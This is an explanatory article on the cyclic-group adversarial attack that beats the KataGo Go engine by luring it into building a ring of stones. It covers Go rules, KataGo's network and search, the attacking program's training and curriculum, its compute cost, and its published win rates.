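# The cyclic-group attack on KataGo and other Go engines: how it works and how often it wins

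## What should a reader know about Go and KataGo first?

The cyclic-group attack beats strong Go programs by luring them into building a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. A team from MIT, UC Berkeley, McGill University and the research organisation FAR AI discovered it in 2022, when they trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that their program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo's strongest network of the day, with KataGo examining 4,096 positions before every move. The same program loses to human amateurs. To understand how this can happen, a reader needs to know a few of Go's rules and have a rough idea of how KataGo chooses a move.

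### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns either placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid or passing. Once placed, a stone stays where it is unless it is captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines (diagonals do not count) form a connected group. A liberty is an empty point next to a group. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures all of its stones and removes them from the board, however large the group is.

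What does protect a group is a pair of eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses on all sides. Here is a black group (X) in the top left corner of the board, with white stones (O) pressed against it and no liberties left except its two eyes:

```
. X . X O
X X X X O
O O O O O
```

If White plays in the corner, the new stone has no liberties, and it captures nothing because Black still has the other eye. Most rule sets forbid the move, and the rest remove the white stone immediately. White can't fill both eyes in one turn, so the group is safe even if Black passes for the rest of the game. Programmers call such a group pass-alive. If Black fills the right-hand eye, though, White can play in the corner, which fills the last liberty and captures all seven black stones.

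To survive, a group without two eyes has to make them, connect to a safe group, or capture some of the stones around it. Sometimes two opposing groups are locked together and each can survive only by capturing the other. Go players call this a capturing race, and its outcome depends on how many liberties each group has. If each group has three liberties and they share none, the player who moves first wins. If the opponent's group has four, moving first is not enough. A player who miscounts by one liberty can therefore lose the whole group.

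Players rarely finish a capture that both consider certain. They call the doomed stones "dead" and leave them on the board. When a game between humans ends, the players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. But "dead" is a prediction that depends on the surrounding stones being safe. If the surrounding group is itself captured, the dead stones inside it are alive again.

In some positions, the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. The ko rule prevents this by forbidding a player to recapture immediately if that would restore the earlier position. The player must first move elsewhere, usually making a threat that the opponent has to answer, and can then recapture. Whether a group survives can therefore depend on threats on the far side of the board.

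Two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets a point for every point on the board that they occupy or surround. Moving first is an advantage for Black, so White receives extra points, called komi. Komi is usually 7.5 points (Wu 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*), but Wang and colleagues used 6.5 in their test games. This difference can change who wins. If Black holds 184 of the 361 points and White holds 177, Black wins by half a point with a komi of 6.5 and loses by half a point with 7.5. Games between strong players are often that close, but capturing a group of forty stones usually swings the score by eighty points, because each of those points moves from one side's total to the other's.

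Two programs cannot discuss which stones are dead, so computer Go needs a rule that scores the board as it stands. KataGo's matches against the attacking program used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stone, and a dead stone still on the board counts for its owner. Wang and colleagues made one exception, which KataGo's training games also use. They removed enemy stones inside pass-alive territory before scoring. In every other case a player must capture dead stones to get the points, so a program that passes too early can lose points that two human players would have awarded it.

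### KataGo's network

David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, published KataGo in 2019. The program learns by playing against itself, starting with random moves. It trains a neural network on the records of those games, then uses the improved network to play the next ones. It receives no human knowledge of strategy apart from some hand-made inputs and a few shortcuts for finishing games. The method comes from AlphaZero, a program by Google's laboratory DeepMind, but Wu made it work with far less computation. His main training run in 2019 took 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. By his estimate, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

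The network takes in the position of the stones, the last five moves, the rules and the komi. It also receives some precomputed facts, such as which stones belong to groups with one, two or three liberties and which areas are pass-alive. It gets no liberty count for groups with four or more liberties, so there it relies on what it has learned.

Two outputs of KataGo's neural network matter for play. The policy head gives a probability to every legal move, which in effect ranks the moves worth trying. The value head estimates the chance that the player to move will win. In training, the policy head learns to reproduce the result of the search described below, so that one evaluation can suggest moves that previously took many evaluations to find. The value head learns from who went on to win the game.

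The value head gets less training signal than the policy head, because each game gives only one result, win or loss, with no indication of which part of the board decided it. Wu therefore also trained the network to predict the final score and the final owner of each point. If the network predicts that a player will own a corner and that player loses it, the correction applies to that corner.

### Search, and what a visit is

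KataGo chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search instead of simply playing the move its policy head rates highest. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step, called a playout, starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates this new position, and the result updates the average value of every move on the path. At each position along the way, the search picks the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus, which is larger for moves the policy head rates highly and shrinks as a move collects playouts. When the search ends, KataGo normally plays the move with the most playouts.

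A small example shows how the two heads share the work. Suppose there are three possible moves, and the policy head gives 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to C. Suppose further that every look into A returns a winning chance of 50%, every look into B 60% and every look into C 40%. (In a real game these estimates shift as the search goes deeper.) The search rule in Wu's paper, worked through by hand with its published constants and without its small bonus for winning by more points, then shares out the playouts like this:

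| Playouts so far | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| 100 | about 26 | about 72 | about 2 |

At first the playouts follow the policy head, and A gets most of them. B keeps returning better results, so it has as many playouts as A after ten and more than A after twenty. The search therefore picks B, whereas the policy head alone would have picked A. The search doesn't try C until the seventeenth playout.

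A good move can go unexamined for a long time if the policy head gives it very little probability. Wu noticed a related problem in training, where a good move could be evaluated badly at first and then not searched again, so he added a rule that forces a minimum number of playouts on some moves during self-play. Every estimate in the tree comes from the same network, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game. If the value head misjudges a certain kind of position, searching more positions of that kind does not correct the error. The search has to look far enough ahead for the mistake to show on the board.

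KataGo's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before a move, including the current one, so twenty playouts make twenty-one visits. With one visit, the network evaluates only the current position, and KataGo chooses its move from the policy head, without using the value head. Players and researchers also call this playing without search.

More visits make KataGo stronger. On the Elo rating scale, a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. Wang and colleagues played KataGo's networks against one another at different settings and estimated that, compared with no search, the network they attacked gains about 325 points from 8 playouts a move and about 1,762 points from 512. They estimated that it is stronger than the best humans beyond roughly 128 playouts. The gain at 512 playouts averages about 196 points for each of the nine doublings from 1 to 512, which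 fits the rule of thumb on KataGo's training site that each doubling of speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 points.

Elo ratings assume that strength lies on a single scale, so a player who beats a strong player should also beat weaker ones. The cyclic attack violates this assumption, because the attacking program beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat. The ratings here come mostly from games between KataGo networks, and KataGo's developers caution in their training history on GitHub that such ratings may not carry over exactly to other programs.

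### How to read a network's name

"KataGo" refers both to the engine, which does the searching, and to a long series of networks that plug into it. Wang and colleagues mainly attacked b40c256-s11840935168-d2898845681, called the 2022 network here. The "b40c256" in its name means that it has 40 blocks and 256 channels. Blocks are the repeated units that make up the network's depth. In the original design, most blocks contain two layers, and each layer combines the network's information about a point with its information about the eight points around it. The network keeps one number per channel for each point on the board.

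The s number counts the samples used in training, and the d number counts the rows of game data the training run had gathered by then. A row is one recorded position together with what the network should have predicted for it. The 2022 network was trained on 11.8 billion samples from 2.9 billion rows, or about four samples per row. Later names often shorten the figures, so s7702m stands for 7,702 million samples.

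Bigger numbers do not always mean a newer or stronger network. The step count restarts when training moves to a new network size, so a later network can have a smaller s. Newer networks can also have fewer blocks. In January 2023, KataGo's developers introduced a network with 18 blocks of a new type, which they described as about as strong as their 60-block networks, and faster.

Wu ran the early training privately, with sponsors. Since November 2020 volunteers have supplied the computing power for a public run named kata1, which started from the best networks of the private runs. The run began generating games with a 60-block network in January 2022, adopted a new 18-block type in March 2023, and added a 28-block version in May 2024. In August 2026 it moved to transformers, the kind of network that language models use. By the autumn of 2026 about 1,500 contributors had uploaded more than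 106 million training games, and the run had released 958 networks. Since March 2022 the engine has also searched a graph of positions instead of a tree. A win rate against "KataGo" therefore means little without the name of the network and the number of visits, because a result against a 2022 network may not hold for one from 2024 or 2026.

### Adversary and victim

Wang and colleagues call the two sides of an attack the adversary and the victim. The victim is an already trained Go engine, in this case KataGo with one particular network. The adversary is a program trained only to beat that victim. It does not need to play good Go, and it mostly does not play well against other opponents.

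The adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player. It cannot alter the board, the rules or the victim's search, but it can use a copy of the victim's network to evaluate positions while choosing its own moves. In earlier work, by contrast, researchers altered the program's input. For instance, Lan and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding two carefully chosen moves to the board could make KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can dictate an opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

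The victim's network also stays fixed during the attack. Unlike a human, who would start to look out for a trick after losing to it twice, KataGo doesn't learn between games unless someone trains a new network. A trick that works today will therefore work again tomorrow against the same network file.

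## How does the attack capture KataGo's group?

Early in the game, the adversary sets up a small group that looks dead, and KataGo builds a closed ring around it. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and uses the small group to help capture the ring. KataGo loses the whole ring unless it captures the small group or breaks out in time.

This made-up position shows the final stage, with KataGo as Black (X) and the adversary as White (O). The letters a and b mark empty points. The white stones outside the ring are assumed to be safe.

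```
. O O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O a X O
O X X X X X X X b
. O O O O O O O .
```

Sixteen black stones form a ring around four white ones. The ring has two liberties, a and b, and the white group inside has only a. If Black plays at a, Black captures the four white stones, leaving four empty points in a row. That is enough room for two eyes, so the ring lives as long as Black answers any white move inside it.

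Suppose Black plays elsewhere instead. White then plays at b, because playing at a first would leave the inside group with no liberties while the ring still had one at b. Black can still save the ring by capturing at a. If Black plays elsewhere again, White plays at a, which fills the ring's last liberty and captures all sixteen stones. The ring and the five points inside it now count for White instead of Black, which changes the score by 42 points.

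In real games both sides usually have more liberties to fill, so the last chance to save the ring comes earlier. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 games that an earlier version of the adversary had won against the 2022 network at 1,600 visits. In each, they counted the moves from the victim's last chance to win until the adversary could capture the ring. This number, which they call moves-to-capture, averaged 6.4 and was only three in six of the games.

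### The steps of the trap

The attacker starts with the inside group, typically a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. The group doesn't need to be able to live. According to a Go player's forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the attacker only has to stop the engine's surrounding stones from breaking out to the rest of the board. The attacker can also start the encirclement later, from dead stones in an area the engine already controls.

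Next, KataGo has to close the ring. The adversary can't force this, but it can make closing the ring a good move. When Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, copied the attack by hand against KataGo at 100,000 visits, filling the gap in the ring was Black's best move by move 95. Surrounding an enemy group is ordinary good play, and KataGo is still winning easily at this stage.

The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and cuts it off from KataGo's other groups. It can do this slowly because KataGo often plays elsewhere. The forum post describes the engine's replies as small, slack moves like those AlphaGo made when it was far ahead. A player who counts liberties at this point may conclude that the attacker will lose the capturing race. That is often true against correct replies, but the post advises continuing anyway.

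While this goes on, KataGo can still save the ring by capturing the inside group, capturing some of the stones that surround the ring, or connecting the ring to another black group. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) recommend capturing the inside group before the ring is in trouble, since that group has few liberties and cannot defend itself. They judge that an amateur would get this right virtually every time, even against the differently shaped rings that later adversaries build.

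Strong players normally leave dead stones alone. Tseng and colleagues note that some beginners rush to capture them, and that this bad habit could remove stones that an adversary would need later. The attack depends on KataGo leaving the inside group on the board after the ring is no longer safe.

Capturing the ring does not win the game if the adversary has given away too much elsewhere. With a komi of 6.5, White needs 178 of the 361 points to win and Black needs 184. If the ring and the area around it are worth 60 points, an adversary playing White needs another 118 of the remaining 301, or about 39%. The researchers' web page *Human games* records one game in which Pelrine captured a bot's ring but lost because the bot had enough points on the rest of the board.

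The trap also needs a large enough board. When Wang and colleagues tried the adversary on smaller boards against the 2022 network at 8,192 visits, it built rings and won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger.

### One game, move by move

Pelrine, a 6-dan player, wrote a commentary on a typical win by the adversary. The victim played Black, using the 2022 network with 1,600 visits. The researchers had patched the victim so that it could pass only when all its legal moves lay inside its own pass-alive territory, which blocked a simpler trick that made the engine pass too early. According to *Game analysis*, the web page with the full record, the adversary used 600 visits and was an earlier version, trained for 498 million steps instead of the final 545 million.

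The adversary opened badly. By move 9 the victim's estimated chance of winning was above 90%, and Pelrine thought a strong human would also have had a large advantage from that position.

At move 20 the adversary began to build a square of four stones in the top left, which by normal standards was dead. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, leaving the centre to Black. Pelrine suspected that this helped the adversary. An engine that is already strong in an area can safely ignore several enemy moves there, and the adversary would later need those free moves.

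At move 74, the adversary returned to its "dead" stones and started using them to surround Black, which took more than a hundred moves. Meanwhile, Black's stones in the top left grew into an isolated group that formed a ring with one stone missing. The gap did not help Black, and Wang and colleagues think the network probably treats such a near-ring like a complete one.

Move 189 decided the game. Until then, Black, the victim, could have saved the group and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues at one point attribute this move to the adversary, but it appears to have been the victim's, since Black plays the odd-numbered moves and their diagram's caption says that the victim could have played elsewhere "instead". The diagram marks a saving move as A. Pelrine thought that any human of the victim's usual strength would have found a saving move trivially, and that someone who had played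 for only a few months might have too.

After move 189 nothing could save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, partly because the patched engine was not allowed to pass while it still had moves outside its own safe territory. White won by 83.5 points, including a komi of 6.5. With every point on the board settled, that means White had 219 points and Black had 142, so White could have lost 41 points to Black and still won.

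The researchers' page *Cyclic attack* lists 24 sample games by the final version of the adversary against the 2022 network, at settings from no search to 10 million visits. The adversary won 20 of them, 18 by more than 100 points, and lost the other four by 127.5 to 282.5 points. The researchers picked these games for display, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack works, but the margins show how much the score depends on a single capture. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary either captures a large group or gives up almost everything in a failed attempt.

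### The victim's winning chances during the game

In a typical loss, the victim's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game. It then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then, the ring may have been impossible to save for many moves.

Wang and colleagues measured this with the cross-entropy loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. If the victim gave probability p to the actual result, the penalty is −ln p. A victim that predicts a 99% chance of winning gets a penalty of 0.01 if it wins and 4.6 if it loses. At 50%, the penalty is 0.69 either way. They averaged the penalty move by move for the 2022 network at 4,096 visits and compared it with the same network's games against itself. In games that the adversary won, the penalty stayed high for most of the game and fell close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the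 end.

That figure counts back from the end of the game, which can come long after the capture. In one randomly chosen game, which lasted 347 moves, the adversary captured the ring at move 273 and play continued for 74 more moves. The victim was White this time, with 4,096 visits. *Game analysis* gives its estimates shortly before the capture:

| Move | Victim's estimate of its chance of winning |
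|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

These swings happened during a ko fight. A ko can change who is winning from one move to the next, so some of the swings may have been justified. But the adversary's estimates moved much more slowly and were less confident throughout, which suggests that the victim's estimates were wrong for at least part of the fight.

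A wrong estimate also affects which moves the victim plays, because KataGo's search prefers moves with better estimated results. If a move that saves the ring and a slack move on the other side of the board both have an estimated 99% chance of winning, the search has almost no basis for choosing between them, and the policy head's initial preference largely decides. KataGo can then ignore the ring for dozens of moves without its estimates ever reflecting the mistake.

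### How the trap fails

Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that the adversary lost to the patched 2022 network at 1,600 visits. In all ten, the adversary built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, before its attack failed.

In six games the adversary never had a clear chance to capture. The victim broke through the encirclement, either by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting its cyclic group to another of its groups. The victim may have detected the danger, but any engine plays such moves to tidy up a game it is winning comfortably, so some of these escapes may have been luck.

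In the other four games, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately, or on its next turn with correct play, but it let the victim escape. In one of them, a capture would have given it a decisive lead, but it played elsewhere and the victim saved the group.

The adversary sometimes delays an urgent move, partly because it does not expect the victim to find a defence. When it looks ahead, it takes the victim's replies straight from the victim's policy head, as if the victim played without search. The real victim does search, so it sometimes finds a defence that the adversary did not predict. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary chose the right move in such cases when it also simulated the victim's search. They mention two other possible causes: the adversary may itself misjudge rings, and it is a weak Go player that makes many mistakes of every kind.

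A second set of games gave similar results. Against the 2022 network at a million visits, the adversary lost nine games out of 50, and Pelrine found that in five of the nine it had held a winning position before making a mistake. The researchers went back to the last winning position in each of these games and let the adversary simulate the victim with different amounts of search. It found the right move with ten simulated visits in two of the positions, while the other three needed 100, 10,000 and 100,000. Across the two samples, the adversary had held a winning position in nine of its 19 losses. The samples are small, and they come from different victim settings.

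The adversary shows the same carelessness in games it wins. An experienced Go player, commenting on the post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, observed that the adversary often reaches a winning position, blunders several times until it is losing again, and still captures the ring. The commenter suggested that the adversary never learned these moves were mistakes because it trained against a few particular networks that rarely punish them.

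## How was the attacking program trained?

The adversary learned Go only from games against KataGo. Wang and colleagues used almost the same procedure that trains KataGo's own networks, but replaced the usual opponent, a copy of the learning program, with a fixed KataGo network. They also changed the search so that it predicts KataGo's replies, and they made KataGo stronger in steps as the adversary improved.

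### The threat model

Wang and colleagues adapted their threat model, which states what an attacker can do and what counts as success, from an experiment with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained one robot to beat another whose program stayed fixed. The attacking robot's movements looked random, yet it reliably won after less than 3% of the training steps its victim had received.

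In the robot experiment, the attacker could not see inside the victim's program. The KataGo attacker has slightly more access, which researchers call gray-box access. It can feed any position into the victim's network and read the output, but it cannot see the weights, the numbers adjusted during training. It therefore can't copy the weights or use them to calculate which positions would cause the network's worst errors. The researchers chose this limit themselves, since KataGo's weights are public. It means the method also applies to engines that an attacker can run but not inspect, such as commercial ones.

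Wang and colleagues judge an attack by its win rate and by how much computation it needs, both in training and for each move. If computation didn't count, an attacker could succeed by training KataGo for longer or letting it search deeper. They also want the adversary to lose to players the victim beats. If a better training method produced a stronger engine than KataGo with a fraction of the computation, they would hesitate to call that an attack.

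KataGo must have weaknesses, because Go is too complex for perfect play. But self-play tends to remove the ones that are easy to find, so training an attacker was not certain to reveal any.

### Victim-play from a random start

In self-play, both sides use the same network and every move can serve as training data. In victim-play, the adversary trains only on its own turns, because training on the victim's turns as well would teach it to imitate KataGo. The rest of its training is much like KataGo's.

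The adversary's network has 6 blocks and 96 channels, while the 2022 network has 40 blocks and 256 channels. Wang and colleagues measured about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations per evaluation for a network of the smaller size and 33 billion for the larger, about 48 times as many. They switched off several settings that make KataGo a versatile teaching tool, such as handicap games and random changes to komi. The training games used boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, and 35% were played at full size.

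The adversary's network started with random weights, partly because the threat model rules out copying the victim's weights. Wang and colleagues also thought a random start would encourage the adversary to explore odd strategies, whereas a copy of KataGo might just become a better Go player.

A random network loses almost every game to a strong one, and if it loses every game, it cannot learn from the results which of its moves were better. Wang and colleagues credit the score and ownership predictions that Wu added to KataGo's training with solving this problem. Suppose the adversary loses one game by 250 points and another by 150 because it kept a corner. The value head has the same target in both games, but the ownership and score targets differ, so the network can learn which stones survive before it has won a game.

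### Adversarial MCTS

KataGo's ordinary search, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), follows the move with the highest sum of value and exploration bonus. Written out, the sum is:

```
V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))
```

Here x is the position the walk has reached and c is the position after a candidate move. N is the number of positions in the tree at or below a given position. V(c) is the average value estimate for c and the positions below it, P(c) is the probability the policy head gives the move, and the constant α sets the weight on exploration. An untried move has no average, so the search uses its parent's average minus a penalty.

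For instance, if α is 1 and N(x) is 101, the square root is 10. A move with a probability of 60% and 24 positions below it gets a bonus of 0.6 × 10 / 25 = 0.24. A move with a probability of 10% and 4 positions below it gets a bonus of 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 0.20. The search tries the second move only if its average value is more than 0.04 higher than the first move's.

When the opponent is to move, ordinary search uses the searching player's own network to look for the reply that is worst for that player. This makes sense in self-play, because the opponent uses the same network. An adversary that relies on its opponent making a particular mistake needs a different way to predict the opponent's replies.

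Wang and colleagues' version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), called Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS), keeps the MCTS rule for selecting moves on the adversary's turns. On the victim's turns, it feeds the position into the victim's network and samples a reply from the probabilities given by the network's policy head.

The change makes the search favor traps that the victim is likely to miss. Suppose only one reply escapes a trap, and the victim's policy head gives that reply a probability of 5%. Once ordinary search finds the escape, it explores that reply more and more and lowers its estimate of the trap's value. Adversarial MCTS follows the escape in only about 5% of its simulations, so it values the trap at close to a win. This estimate is correct if the victim plays without search.

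The second change is that N and V include only positions where the adversary is to move or the game has ended. If the tree contains the position after an adversary move, three victim replies, and one adversary answer to the first reply, ordinary search would count all five positions. Adversarial MCTS counts only the three that follow the victim's replies and averages the value over them.

This is likely because the adversary's network trains only on positions where the adversary is to move, so its estimates for other positions would be unreliable. A finished game needs no estimate because the rules determine the result. The adversary uses the same weighted counts to choose the move it actually plays, and moves with larger counts are more likely to be chosen.

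### Simulating the victim's search

Wang and colleagues trained the original adversary with A-MCTS-S (S stands for "sample"), the low-compute version of the algorithm. It evaluates the victim's network once for each simulated victim turn. It models a victim without search almost exactly but underestimates a victim that searches, so the adversary sometimes misses a defence that KataGo then finds.

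When KataGo plays without search, it averages the policy head's output over rotated and mirrored copies of the board, a step that the simpler simulation of the victim leaves out. A variant called A-MCTS-S++ includes this step, which can require up to eight times as much computation to simulate the victim. It did no better than the simpler version against the patched 2022 network at 4,096 visits.

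The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, runs a complete search for the victim at each of the victim's turns in the tree. If that search uses the real victim's settings, its prediction can be wrong only because the search is random. However, these complete searches multiply the computation needed for training and playing by the victim's number of visits. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits could need about 2.5 million victim visits for a single move.

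Better predictions helped most when the lower-compute version won few games. An earlier adversary, which won by getting KataGo to pass too early, had trained only against the 2022 network without search. When that network had 8 visits, this adversary won 15% of games with the lower-compute version and 88% with the recursive one. At 16 visits, even the recursive version won only 8%, so accurate predictions could not keep this weak attack working once the network searched a little more.

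For the cyclic attack, the gain from recursive search depended on how much the adversary had trained. A version trained for 498 million steps won every test game with recursive search, but not with sampling. The final version did so well with sampling that recursive search brought no improvement against victims with up to 128 visits. Wang and colleagues found a full simulation impractical at higher visit counts.

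A partial simulation takes much less computation. If the real victim uses a million visits and the adversary simulates it with 100, the simulation adds about 60,000 visits per move, or 6% of the victim's total. Wang and colleagues tested partial simulation with a version of the adversary trained for 503 million steps, against a victim using 8,192 visits. The win rate tended to rise with the number of simulated visits, though unevenly, and they played only 48 games at each setting. They recommend partial simulation for future attacks on engines that search a lot.

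They also proposed training a separate network to predict the victim's moves from its games against the adversary. This would take no more computation per move than the low-computation version. The easiest way to build such a network is to start from a copy of the victim's, but that would require access to the victim's weights. Starting from random weights would not, but they expected this to take a very large number of games.

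### The passing patch

The first adversary beat the 2022 network, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass while the adversary was ahead under computer scoring. Wang and colleagues then patched the network to prevent early passes and trained a new adversary from a random start, which learned to capture rings of stones.

The first adversary took only 20.4 V100 GPU-days to train, and it lost all 1,000 test games against the patched victim. The patch restricts passes and also stops KataGo from playing inside its own pass-alive territory, because an engine that is not allowed to pass could otherwise fill in its own eyes and lose safe stones. The patch had little effect on ordinary strength. The patched network won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

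The patch created a new weakness. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever fills one of them gets captured. Both players should leave the area alone and pass if there is nothing else to do. The patch does not allow the engine to pass in that situation, so it plays into the seki and loses its stones. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained another adversary that started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. It learned to set up sekis, which beat the patched victim but not the unpatched one. The cyclic attack does not depend on the patch, since it also beats the unpatched 2022 network.

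### The curriculum

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary on a curriculum of 28 increasingly strong victims, all with the passing patch, because it would have learned little if its first opponent had been the 2022 network. The first victim was a network from early in KataGo's training that was the same size as the adversary's network.

| Step | Victim's network | Victim's visits | Win rate needed to move on |
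|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | three early networks with 6 blocks | 1 | 50% |
| 4–6 | networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks | 1 | 50% |
| 7–10 | four earlier networks with 40 blocks | 1 | 50% |
| 11 | 2022 network | 1 | 50% |
| 12–28 | 2022 network | 2 to 131,072 | 75% |

From step 11 onwards, the network stays the same and only the number of search visits increases. It doubles at each step, except that it goes from 1,024 to 1,600 and then to 4,096. The 75% threshold doesn't apply to the last step, at 131,072 visits, because there is no later step to move to.

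The later steps took far more compute, because a game requires more compute when the victim uses more visits. According to Tseng and colleagues, the first saved version that could beat the 2022 network without search had trained for 227 million steps, which took 164 GPU-days. The remaining 318 million steps took about 2,059 GPU-days, or roughly nine times as much per step.

Most of the adversary's training steps were in the early part of the curriculum. For the first 498 million steps, it faced only victims with at most 256 visits. It went through the nine remaining levels, from 512 to 131,072 visits, in the last 47 million steps.

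### How the strategy changed

To see when the ring appeared, Pelrine reviewed games from about ten points in the training run. At each point, Wang and colleagues sampled five games against each of four victims: the first network in the curriculum, a 20-block network, and the 2022 network with 1 visit and with 4,096 visits. Five games are too few to estimate win rates precisely, but enough to show what kind of trap the adversary was using.

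At first the adversary won mainly against the weakest network. Pelrine found no consistent plan in these games. The victim usually misjudged some capture, often one only a move or two away. Pelrine concluded that early KataGo networks without search have trouble judging liberties in many kinds of position.

By about 220 million steps, the adversary was consistently beating the 20-block network and the 2022 network without search. Its method by then was to let the victim build one very large group with few liberties, then surround that group with kos and single stones in atari (stones the victim could capture on its next move). The victim often lost by filling one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, which let the adversary capture everything. The large group sometimes formed a ring, but more often did not.

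This method had no chance against a victim with 4,096 visits, because the victim could usually still save the group until just before the capture, and a search that looks a few moves ahead will detect the danger. The adversary's results against the weakest network also got worse. When far ahead, this network played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to capture the stones in atari and save the group. Pelrine suspected that this, rather than a better understanding of the trap, explained the results.

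From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly built rings, but until nearly 500 million steps it still struggled against victims that used search. Pelrine again attributes this to the length of the trap. Successful attacks on the 2022 network at 4,096 visits seemed to need a moves-to-capture of at least three, and many of the adversary's rings at this stage fell short of that, often because of kos and loose stones left over from the earlier method. Towards the end of training, the adversary produced rings that were already lost further ahead of the capture, and it began to beat victims that used more search.

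The cyclic attack therefore developed from a more general attack on large groups. This conclusion is inferred from small samples, but Tseng and colleagues also classify the version at 227 million training steps as non-cyclic.

### What the training cost

Wang and colleagues estimate that the original adversary took a total of 2,223 V100 GPU-days of computing time. They used four newer kinds of Nvidia chip and converted the time to V100 GPU-days by measuring how fast each one generated games.

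The computing power used to train KataGo is harder to establish, because volunteers with many kinds of hardware supplied much of it. Wang and colleagues started from the last private training run, for which Wu had published the number of chips and days. That run used 6,730 GPU-days and produced 1.23 billion rows of data. The 2022 network was trained on 2.90 billion rows, so they scaled up in proportion and got 15,881 GPU-days. They regard this as a minimum, since the later rows came from larger networks and deeper searches. Tseng and colleagues (2024) later estimated 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the adversary's training compute from 14% to about 10% of KataGo's.

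The adversary was strong well before the end of training. The win rates below were measured against the patched 2022 network at 4,096 visits, and the last is based on 1,052 games.

| Adversary's training cost (V100 GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's cost, 2023 estimate | Share of KataGo's cost, 2024 estimate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 5.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 10.3% | 95.7% |

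The last thousand GPU-days hardly changed the result at 4,096 visits, because they mostly paid for training against victims that searched much more.

The adversary played about 1.01 million training games, less than 2% of the 56.6 million used to train the 2022 network. Its games took more compute on average because the victim searched deeply in the later ones.

### A similar attack on AlphaZero

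At about the same time, Timbers, Bard and colleagues at DeepMind developed a similar method to measure how badly a game-playing program can do against an opponent that has learned to beat it (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2022). The strategy that does best against a particular opponent is called a best response, and the opponent's exploitability is how much more that strategy gains than it could against perfect play. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions. A program trained to approximate the best response gives a lower bound, because the true best response must do at least as well.

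Both methods use AlphaZero-style training, predict the victim's moves during search from its own policy, and increase how much the victim searches as training goes on. Wang and colleagues also used a series of victim networks, starting with weak early ones, and repeated the attack after patching the first weakness they found.

The two attacks differed more in their victims than in their methods. Timbers and colleagues attacked a private copy of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. No one had tested that copy against humans or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of other programs. Depending on the chain, their estimates for AlphaZero with 800 visits ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human. They argued from this that their own result went further, since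 the 2022 KataGo network at high visits is far stronger than any human. The comparison is rough because it assumes that Elo differences add up along each chain, and adversaries violate that assumption.

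## How often does the attack win, and does more search stop it?

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) first presented an adversary that exploited early passes. It won fewer than 10% of its games once the 2022 network had just 128 visits. The next version of the paper added the cyclic attack, which is much harder to stop with search. The fully trained original cyclic adversary won 72% of its games against the same network with ten million visits. More search does lower its win rate, but slowly and with a great deal of computation.

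### Win rates against the 2022 network

The table shows the results that Wang and colleagues published in July 2023 for the fully trained adversary, which used 600 visits per move in every match. The last column gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for each win rate, calculated from the number of games won. The researchers use the same method in their charts.

| Victim | Visits | Search threads | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
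|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Unpatched | 1 (no search) | 1 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| Unpatched | 1,000,000 | 10 | 41 of 50 | 82% | 68.6–91.4% |
| Unpatched | 10,000,000 | 1,024 | 36 of 50 | 72% | 57.5–83.8% |

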